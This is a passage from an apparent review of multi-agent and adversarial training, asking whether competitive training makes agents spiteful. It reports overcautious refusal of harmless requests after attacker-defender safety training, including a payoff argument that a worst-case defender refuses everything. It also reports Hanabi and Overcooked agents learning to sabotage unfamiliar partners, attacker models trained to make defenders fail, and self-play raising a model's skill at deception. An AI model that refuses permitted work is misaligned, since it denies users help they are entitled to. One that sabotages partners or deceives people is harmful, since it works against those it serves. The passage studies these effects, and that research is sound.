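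Training with more partners doesn't guarantee that those partners differ in useful ways. *PopGen* (2026) reports how Overcooked agents act with partners that do only part of the work. With a partner that served soup but never fetched onions, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while POPPLAY, an agent trained with partners designed to behave differently from one another, put in about five per game. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent never started it either and picked up dishes about 22 times per game. An agent trained by fictitious co-play also didn't start the pot, though it picked up far fewer dishes. An agent that leaves these steps undone isn't free-riding, because it loses the reward too.

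Other methods try to make the partners more like people. Some give them odd preferences, such as carrying dishes, because people have habits that don't help the score. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) blends several partners' strategies in random proportions and trains the agent to recognise how skilled its current partner is. The agent outscored earlier ones in all five original kitchens when its partner was a network imitating human play.

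In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, so that it would have to learn habits that work anywhere. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Its agent did better than fictitious co-play and four other methods in tests that included games with 73 people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people and found that the agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

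Varied starting situations help a lot in the original Overcooked, so Gessler and colleagues built a harder version, OvercookedV2. Cooks see only what is near them, recipes change, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. Serving the wrong dish can lose points. In one type of kitchen, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. In another, the cooks learn only whether each delivery was right, so they have to work out a signal as they go. In the third, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. The table gives scores for the simpler kitchen of each type.

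| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: other runs | Varied starts: other runs | Other-play: other runs | Fictitious co-play: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback on deliveries | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Partner's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

None of the methods solved the task. The best score with strangers was 112, and the best in the three larger kitchens was 62. Fictitious co-play scored low partly because its agents hadn't learned the game well. They averaged only 22 even with copies of themselves in the last kitchen in the table. Gessler and colleagues suspect the agents had too few training partners.

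Negative scores like these can arise without hostility. The self-play agents had private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter. Unfamiliar partners misread these signals, and some pairs kept serving the wrong soup. A pair that scored −81 would have done better by standing still. Each agent harmed its partner, although training had rewarded it only for shared success.

### Melting Pot

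Melting Pot, a test suite that places trained agents among unfamiliar players, covers a wider range of payoffs than Overcooked or Hanabi. In some tests the trained agents are the majority, and in others they are the minority and have to adapt to the other players' habits.

Rewarding agents for everyone's success does not always make them better partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found that agents trained on the group's total reward often coped less well with new social situations than agents trained on their own individual reward. Agapiou and colleagues got a similar result in the larger second version of the suite. They explain that a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and can reward it for doing nothing while others work. One exception was Clean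 Up, where someone has to clean a river before anyone can harvest food, and only agents trained on shared reward did much better than random play.

The trained agents did especially badly in a cooking game much like Overcooked, where they scored about the same as an agent that moved at random. In one test, the random agent beat all of them because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners, while the trained agents interfered. An agent can therefore hinder unfamiliar partners whether it was trained on its own reward or on the group's.

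Melting Pot contains zero-sum games, common-payoff games and social dilemmas, but trains a separate set of agents for each, so its published scores can't show whether habits learned in a zero-sum game carry over to another kind. Researchers could still use the suite to test this, because several of its games share a format. Players collect items that represent choices, and when two players meet, their items determine the payoffs. One version is rock-paper-scissors and another is the stag hunt. Researchers could train one group of agents on rock-paper-scissors and a comparison group on a version with shared rewards, then put both in the stag hunt. They would have to make the items look alike across games, so that agents didn't fail merely because the objects were new.

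### Agents that learned to sabotage strangers

In the cases so far, agents harmed their partners by accident. Some cooperative agents have learned to harm their partners because training rewarded them for it. The researchers training them wanted partners with different habits. A natural way to get them is to reward an agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with a chosen outsider. A low score with the outsider is supposed to show that the agent has found a different way to play.

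Cui and colleagues tested a simple version of this in two-player Hanabi. In about three-quarters of its training games, an agent played with a copy of itself, and its reward was the score. In the rest, it played with a different, fixed agent, and its reward was the negative of the score. The training therefore combined pure teamwork with something close to a zero-sum contest, except that the other player still behaved like a teammate.

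The agents averaged almost 24 points with copies of themselves and almost zero with other agents. Incompatible conventions explain only part of this gap. Cui and colleagues counted how often the agents played a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable. An ordinary agent playing with its copy does this about 0.06 times per game, by mistake or as a gamble.

| Training method | Sabotages per game with the agent's own outsider | Sabotages per game with other outsiders |
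|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 1.1 to 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ADVERSITY, the revised method | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 |

The agents had learned to recognize when their partner wasn't a copy of themselves, and to sabotage the game when it wasn't. The most interesting results are in the last column, which covers outsiders the agents had never met in training. The sabotage probably spread to them because each agent had trained with only its copy and one outsider. In that training, "sabotage this outsider" and "sabotage anyone who isn't a copy" earned the same reward, just as running to the coin and running to the right-hand end did in the goal misgeneralization experiment.

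This is the closest that cooperative games come to a learned disposition to harm others, but it does not show spite. The agents were still playing Hanabi and had no sign that a low score no longer earned reward. By the standard of their training reward, they lost nothing through sabotage. A useful follow-up would add to training a few outsiders with whom a high score earns reward. If the agents then stopped sabotaging new partners, that would suggest the sabotage had spread because training had too little variety. Ordinary zero-sum self-play has a similar lack of variety, since every other player the agent meets is an opponent.

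Cui and colleagues' revised method, ADVERSITY, prevents sabotage by hiding from the agent which partner it is playing with. After each of the agent's moves, the training program simulates how the game might continue. Usually the simulated partner is a copy of the agent, and the agent receives the normal reward. Sometimes the partner is the outsider, and the program reverses the reward. It then also redraws the hidden cards to be consistent with the outsider having made all the earlier moves. Because the same visible history can lead to either partner, the agent can't save its bad moves for the outsider. It has to find moves that work with its copy but that the outsider would misinterpret.

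This relies on hidden cards. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) points out that the program has nothing to reinterpret in a game where the players see everything. Its method, CoMeDi, is instead meant to make games with copies and games with outsiders look alike. When Lauffer and colleagues tried CoMeDi in Cramped Room, its agents scored 220 with their own partners. With outsiders they scored 2, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked it. Lauffer's team also added a square to a coin-collecting game, where both players lost 0.1 points for every step either spent on it. CoMeDi agents learned to use that square when playing with outsiders.

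Lauffer and colleagues show with a small common-payoff game that hiding the partner's identity can't always work.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one pair plays A and C and the other plays B and E. Training maximises the pairs' combined score minus a quarter of what the players score after the pairs swap partners. Each pair scores 1 together and 0 after swapping, so the total is 2. If the first pair's column player switches from C to D, its own pair's score drops to 0.9, but an outsider who plays B now gets −1 instead of 0. The total rises to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15, so training favours D, although D is worse than C whatever the other player does. The player gives up 0.1 with its own partner to lower an outsider's score by 1, without knowing whether it has met its partner or an outsider.

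Lauffer and colleagues address this with the best-reply requirement they also used against self-sabotage. D is never a best reply, so the player goes back to C. In Cramped Room, agents trained this way scored 240 both with their own partners and with outsiders. That kitchen apparently has few incompatible ways of cooking well, and the near-zero scores from the other methods came from sabotage. The safeguard makes training about three times slower, and they have no proof that agents always end up satisfying the requirement.

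## Generative adversarial networks and other attacker-defender training

Developers also train networks against each other to teach one of them a skill, such as generating convincing faces or resisting attempts to trick it. They don't care which network wins, and they later use that skill without the opponent.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a fake sample, such as an image. The discriminator, D, receives either a fake or a real image x from the training data and outputs the probability that it is real. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) writes the contest as

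min over G of max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E is an average, taken over real images in the first term and over fakes in the second. The discriminator raises V by giving real images high probabilities and fakes low ones. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing fakes that the discriminator rates as real. The game is zero-sum because the discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it. At the game's solution, the fakes follow the same distribution as the real images, and the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every image.

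According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the zero-sum version of GAN training is mostly of theoretical interest. It also gives the generator a weak training signal early on, when the discriminator spots fakes easily. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, the signal is proportional to 0.01. Developers therefore usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), the log of that probability, which makes the signal proportional to 0.99.

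With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose the discriminator rates two fakes, and we count only the payoffs from those.

| Probabilities for the two fakes | Discriminator's average payoff | Generator's, zero-sum version | Generator's, practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | −2.31 | 2.31 | −2.31 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

In the practical version, both networks gain by moving from the first row to the second, but for any single fake, the generator still does better with a higher probability and the discriminator with a lower one. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) also points to a proof that the two versions are strategically equivalent.

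The word "disposition" doesn't apply to a GAN. After training, developers usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator, which turns noise into images. The generator has no other player to help or harm and no payoff to give up. If developers keep the discriminator, it might wrongly rate real photographs from a new camera as fake, but that error in classifying images wouldn't be evidence of how the network treats people.

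### Classifiers trained against worst-case inputs

Image classifiers can also train against an adversary, and here researchers can measure what outlasts the contest. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, θ, to reduce its loss (a measure of error) on each image x with label y. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

where δ is a small change to the image, chosen from an allowed set to do the most damage. The adversary gains exactly what the classifier loses.

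*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and proved that the trade-off exists in a simple setting. An invented example shows how it can arise. A classifier has to tell cats from dogs using one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. The strong feature is either +1, indicating a cat, or −1, indicating a dog, and is right 95% of the time. The weak features average +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on it. But an adversary that can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse that average, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift can't change the strong feature's sign, so a classifier that relies on that feature alone is right 95%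 of the time with or without the adversary.

That classifier loses about five percentage points of accuracy when nobody is attacking, much as a cautious player in a stag hunt gives up the stag. The loss isn't inevitable, though. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studied robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images and the new classifier then trains adversarially on those as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this reduced errors on both ordinary and altered images.

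Adversarial training can also help with later tasks that have no adversary. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares classifiers trained with and without an adversary on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When adapted to 12 other classification tasks and to locating objects in pictures, the adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat the others, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This is probably because they had learned more useful features. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of adversarially trained classifiers correspond better to what people see in an image.

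This comparison is cleaner than those in the Diplomacy experiments because its control is a network trained without an adversary. But only features carried over, and a classifier has no partner, so the comparison can't show whether adversarial training affects how a system treats one.

### Designers rewarded for a learner's failure

In adversarial environment design, one system builds the tasks that another trains on. The simplest designer, like the adversary that pushed Pinto's simulated robots, is rewarded whenever the learner does badly. It can get the maximum reward by building a maze with no exit, but the learner learns nothing useful from it.

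*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) fixes this with a method called PAIRED. It adds a second agent, the antagonist, that attempts the same tasks as the learner. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the learner's. This difference estimates the learner's regret, which is how much better it could have done. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 1.

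| Task | Learner's score | Antagonist's score | Designer's reward for failure alone | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Long maze with an exit | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for the learner's failure chooses the maze with no exit, while one rewarded for the learner's regret chooses the long maze, where the learner has something to learn. Rewarding regret stops the designer from building hopeless tasks without making the game cooperative, since the learner still tries to reduce the regret that the designer tries to increase. Lauffer and colleagues' ban on self-sabotage works in a similar way.

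Some newer systems still reward the environment designer only when the programs it trains fail. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write both the training environments and the programs that act in them. The designer keeps whichever new environment most reduces the programs' success. To stop the designer from building impossible environments, the team restricted it to helper functions that guarantee a solution, and left regret to future work. The system also keeps old programs and computes an equilibrium mixture of them, so that skill at new tasks doesn't replace skill at old ones.

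The resulting mixture solved three standard mazes every time, although these were much simpler than the training mazes. In a driving simulator, it averaged 0.71 out of 1 in an unfamiliar town, against 0.62 for the newest program alone, over two training runs. This robustness is useful, but the training could also make a program too cautious. Other drivers braked suddenly or ran red lights during training, so a program might learn to wait for dangers that are rare in ordinary traffic. The driving test could reveal this, but Sygkounas and colleagues count collisions, red-light violations and timeouts together as failures. Counting timeouts separately, in a town with well-behaved drivers, would be a simple test for caution.

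### Language models as attacker and defender

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models in a similar contest. An attacker model rewrites a request, a defender model replies, and a third model judges the result. The defender should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, however the attacker words them.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The core reward is zero-sum and has two parts. The defender gains a point if its reply is harmless and loses one if it isn't. It also gains a point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. If the parts have equal weight, the defender's payoffs are as follows,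 and the attacker's are the same with the signs reversed.

| Defender's choice | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 2 | 0 |
| **Answer** | −2 | 2 |

The worst payoff from refusing is 0 and the worst from answering is −2, so a maximin defender, which maximizes its worst-case payoff, refuses everything. A defender that believes a request is harmful with probability p expects 2p from refusing and 2 − 4p from answering, so it should refuse when p is above one-third. Half the requests in training start out harmful, so a defender that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones would be right to refuse them all. After deployment, when perhaps one request in a hundred is harmful, refusing everything would make it nearly useless. Refusals of harmless requests are thus the closest available measure of worst-case caution in these experiments.

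Liu and colleagues also prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. A defender that refuses everything would also meet this guarantee, so they had to test separately whether their defender stays helpful.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, kept the zero-sum safety reward but used separate networks for attacker and defender, because opposite objectives can interfere when they train the same weights. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one network for both roles. It keeps the zero-sum reward so that the two roles cannot both raise their scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the contest. If both could score well from weak attacks, for instance, neither would have an incentive to improve.

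Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum reward. They argue that it lets the attacker win too easily, by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish benefits neither side. AdvGame also uses separate networks for the attacker and defender, and its judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one.

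The next table gives percentages before and after training for several open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The figures for harmful answers and harmless requests come from WildJailbreak, a test set whose harmless requests look like attacks. General helpfulness is the share of a model's replies on another test, AlpacaEval 2, that a judge prefers to a reference model's.

| Training | Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | General helpfulness |
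|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama, 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen, 14B | 58.3 → 7.6 | 100 → 94.4 | 38.1 → 31.0 |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama, 8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 24.2 → 24.1 |
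| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama, 8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 | 29.9 → 32.8 |

Most rows show useful robustness, with far fewer harmful answers and only a few more refusals of harmless requests. The model in the last row, trained with the reward designed not to be zero-sum, was clearly overcautious, refusing 30% of the harmless requests. Its general helpfulness rose slightly, so a model can be overcautious with suspicious-looking requests and still do well on ordinary ones.

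The groups used different judges, so small differences between their results mean little. The Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained with Self-RedTeam answered 72.8% of the harmless requests, while Liu's team reported 93.6% for its version.

### Where the excess caution comes from

Comparisons within each project are more informative, because some remove the contest and keep the rest of the training. Wen and colleagues did this with the 7B Qwen model, training one version on plain harmful requests without an attacker and another against an attacker that had stopped learning. The fourth column gives results on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

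| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The model trained without an opponent refused half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Training against a learning attacker made the defender less cautious but also led to somewhat more harmful answers. This is consistent with the rewards. The attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender has to learn to tell harmless requests from attacks.

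Liu's experiments also suggest that something other than competition caused much of the drop in helpfulness. Their 14B Qwen model's general helpfulness score fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play, but a version that trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, fell almost as far, to 22.5%. A self-play version that didn't write out private reasoning before replying scored 37.7%. When Liu's team mixed ordinary helpful replies into training, the self-play model that did reason privately scored 38.1%.

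Private reasoning had the opposite effect on Llama. Without it, the self-play model answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, and the full method raised this to 93.6%. The same contest can therefore produce a reasonable model or an overcautious one, depending on details unrelated to the payoffs.

Some adversarial methods make models safer almost entirely by making them refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, LLM-LAT, which nearly eliminated harmful answers. But the Llama model trained with it answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 92.4%.

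AdvGame's safety gains are also hard to credit to its non-zero-sum reward, because these comparisons don't change the reward alone. Qwen trained with the version closest to Self-RedTeam gave harmful answers to 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 41.1% under Self-RedTeam, but that version used separate networks as well as a different reward. In the main version, replacing the pairwise judge with one that scored single replies raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.5% to 30.8%, while freezing the attacker raised it only to 16.6%.

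### A cooperative alternative

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attacker with a helper. In WaltzRL, its training method, a conversation model drafts a reply and a feedback model suggests changes if the draft is harmful or refuses needlessly. The feedback model's main reward is the conversation model's score after the revision minus its score before, with smaller rewards for correct labels and format. If a useless refusal worth 0 becomes a good answer worth 1, the feedback model gains 1, and it loses 1 if it spoils a good answer. The same improvement therefore raises both models' rewards. The developers deploy the two models together, so an attack has to get past both.

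Starting from Llama 8B, WaltzRL cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%. It also cut refusals on OR-Bench, another set of harmless but sensitive requests, from 45.3% to 9.9%, whereas the zero-sum methods increased refusals of harmless requests. Scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness barely changed. Cooperation explains little of the drop in refusals, because an ordinary model trained alone with the same conversation reward got OR-Bench refusals down to 11.9%. The drop probably owes more to the training data, which included many requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. Cooperation made a larger difference to safety, since the model trained alone still gave harmful answers to 13.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks.

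### The attacker's own behaviour

The largest published project of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT‑Red learned to make a varied group of defender models fail. The defenders earned reward for resisting it and for finishing their original tasks, so a defender that stopped working would miss part of the reward. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT‑5.6, which failed on 0.05% of one class of GPT‑Red's attacks. OpenAI reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected in tests that included checks for refusals of legitimate requests.

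These studies measure what defenders tell users, not how a model treats a rival after the contest. A defender that refuses a harmless request has probably mistaken it for a harmful one. The attackers are more relevant to spite, since their training rewards them for another model's failure. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use GPT‑Red's abilities. Paulus and colleagues also use separate networks for attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to produce harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

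Self-RedTeam's defender, however, has also trained as an attacker. It did better on the safety tests than before, but those tests don't give it the option of accepting a loss to make someone else lose too. Liu's team has already trained one version of the same model by self-play and another only as a defender, which is most of what an experiment on this would need. Researchers could offer both versions, along with the original, the choice of giving up one point to destroy three of a stranger's. They would first have to equalize the amount of training, since self-play used about 50% more samples. If only the self-play version accepted, its training as an attacker would be the most likely cause.

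## Language models trained by self-play on zero-sum games

Self-RedTeam used a contest to teach a model which requests to refuse. Since 2025, other groups have trained language models on zero-sum board, card and bargaining games in the hope of improving their general reasoning. So far, researchers have mostly tested these models on maths problems, though they could easily test how the models behave towards strangers.

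### One model on both sides

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives one card, and can then bet another chip or pass. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which are worth different amounts to each player.

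A single model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. On each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then its move. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training makes the reasoning and moves from the winning side more likely and those from the losing side less likely.

The two sides often have unequal chances. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side says less about how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline, b, for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, the baseline becomes 0.95b + 0.05R, and the strength of the training signal is

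A = R − b.

If the first player has been averaging 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the less expected win has more effect on training. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

### Better reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of maths and general reasoning questions that had not appeared in training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

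| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models with "Base" in their names, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, gained the most. Some of their improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than the 24.5% won by a program that moved at random. The last two models in the table gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

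The gains also don't require an opponent. Training Qwen3-4B-Base directly on maths problems raised its average to 46.0%, slightly more than the games did. The maths-trained model is therefore a good comparison for a test of spite, because it gained about as much reasoning ability as the game-trained model without being trained against an opponent.

To see what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the self-play model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. When holding the jack, for example, it worked out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, and it set out algebra problems in much the same way. Explicit calculation of expected value carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games and 28% of solutions.

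The main patterns were all reasoning techniques. The same method could track attitudes by counting how often the model writes about beating or hurting the other party, first in the games and then in non-competitive conversations. This would be an easy way to check whether training had also strengthened hostile reasoning.

Training also made Qwen3-4B-Base better at deception. In a game called Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. The model won 49.6% of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 84.0% afterwards, though it had never practised the game. Because the rules call for deception, the result is evidence that the model became more able to deceive, but it doesn't show whether the model would lie more often elsewhere.

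### From three games to hundreds

The supply of games limits this kind of training. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games inside three templates, each based on one of SPIRAL's games. The model writes the rules, while fixed code in the template assigns the rewards. A second model then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different winners. The first model proposed 80 games, of which 26 passed all the checks. Together with the three original games, these made 29 families of games and 336 variants.

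Li and colleagues first trained smaller models to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, then trained them further through self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. With only the three original games and SPIRAL's learning rule, the score was 60.6% after imitation and 62.5% after self-play.

Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning. When Li and colleagues had the model copy the moves without the reasoning, its average score fell to 28.8%. Copying the stronger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised the average to 60.8%, almost as much as copying its games.

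Still, training on the games worked slightly better for three of the four models tested, and it needs no human-written answers. With the number of training games held fixed, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. Developers therefore have a reason to use more of this training, and they can generate the games automatically.

This growth could matter for dispositions even if no single game has much effect. In the goal misgeneralization experiments described earlier, a wrong goal persisted when too few training situations penalized it. Every GameSmith template scores its games as zero-sum, so hundreds of new variants add no situation in which a spiteful model would score worse than a selfish one. But because GameSmith separates rules from rewards, it is also convenient for a controlled experiment. Researchers could keep the negotiation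 rules, change the fixed code to reward each player for its own gains, and train a second model on the modified games.

### Bargaining for a lead

Simple Negotiation is scored as a zero-sum game, although it resembles a general-sum one because players who value resources differently can both gain by trading. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) explains that the player whose resources are worth more at the end wins.

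Suppose both players hold resources worth 50, and a trade would raise the agent's to 52 and the other player's to 55. An agent that wants resources would accept, but one that wants to win has reason to refuse, giving up 2 to deny the other player 5. If we saw only the resources, we would conclude from the refusal that the agent was spiteful, with a k above 2/5.

Of SPIRAL's three games, Simple Negotiation comes closest to rewarding a player for giving up resources to harm its opponent. It rewards agents for doing better than others, which is the route to such behavior that Macé and colleagues worry about most. The model may simply learn to win when the rules call for it, or it may learn to oppose other players' gains in general. Offering it the same trade in a game scored only on its own resources would help to distinguish these possibilities.

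The model would also have to bargain competently, which isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues found that SPIRAL-style training often stalls in this game. Nearly all matches begin to end the same way, so the reward equals the baseline, A is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Their remedy detects this and strengthens the signal from rare outcomes, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average win rate in the negotiation against three stronger models from 16.8% to 32.4%. A model stuck at the lower level might turn down good trades because it bargains badly, and an observer could mistake that for ill will.

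An earlier experiment changed the players' attitudes to each other directly, by changing the reward. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players talk about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each values the items differently, and if their final proposals don't match, both get nothing. With X for a player's own points and Y for the other player's, the reward is

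X + λY.

This is the earlier formula for spite with λ = −k. A model trained with λ = −1 therefore receives rewards as if k were 1. The next table shows how the agent's reward for one invented deal depends on λ.

| Outcome | Agent's points | Other player's points | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 | −2 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

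In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games with a copy of itself and then learned from the conversations with above-average rewards. With λ = 0, its average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. With λ = 1, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6. With λ = −1, the models got better at reaching agreements with their own copies, but in preliminary trials even the best of them routinely failed to reach agreements with people. They also did not improve against GPT-4.

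This does not necessarily show that zero-sum training makes models bad partners. In the game with λ = −1, refusing the deal in the table is correct, because the agent would lose 2 by accepting it. The failures could also come from conventions the model learned by playing with copies of itself, or from incompetence, since the untrained model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games.

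Liao and colleagues tested each model only under the reward it had trained on. An informative next step would be to have the model trained with λ = −1 play the λ = 0 game with the model trained there. If it could state that the deal was worth 6 to it and still refused because the other player would get 8, it would have carried over a tendency to put staying ahead first.

### MARSHAL's three specialists

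In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled comparison of zero-sum and cooperative training. They trained one specialist each on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, all from Qwen3-4B and with the same method and number of steps. Mini Hanabi has eight cards in two colours, and both players earn a point for each card either of them places, up to four points. They also trained a fourth model, the generalist, on all three games.

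They then had the models answer maths and science questions in two multi-agent systems. In AutoGen, the agents work together on an answer. In MAD, one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. The table gives each model's Mini Hanabi score as a percentage of the maximum, and its average score over seven sets of questions in each system.

| Training | Mini Hanabi | AutoGen | MAD |
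|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.48 | 80.15 | 75.01 |
| Kuhn poker | 44.98 | 81.54 | 74.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 81.54 | 73.70 |
| All three games | 54.33 | 82.15 | 75.96 |

Both zero-sum specialists got much better at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, without training on it. The tic-tac-toe specialist gained about 20 points, four-fifths of what the Hanabi specialist gained. If zero-sum training had made these models unwilling to help a partner, their scores should have fallen.

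Yuan and colleagues draw a different conclusion, writing that the cooperatively trained agent "excels in the cooperative AutoGen framework", while agents trained on competitive games do best in MAD. The AutoGen results hardly support this, because the poker specialist's average equals the Hanabi specialist's. The Hanabi specialist did beat the tic-tac-toe specialist by 1.4 points, but only because it correctly answered two more of the 30 questions on one maths competition and two more of the 40 on another. On the other five sets combined, the tic-tac-toe specialist was slightly ahead.

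MAD also isn't competitive in the relevant sense. Its agents take opposing roles, but Yuan and colleagues score the group on whether the final answer is right. In one example, the tic-tac-toe specialist noted that it was on the negative side and should look for a different answer to convince the judge, but it was just following MAD's instructions.

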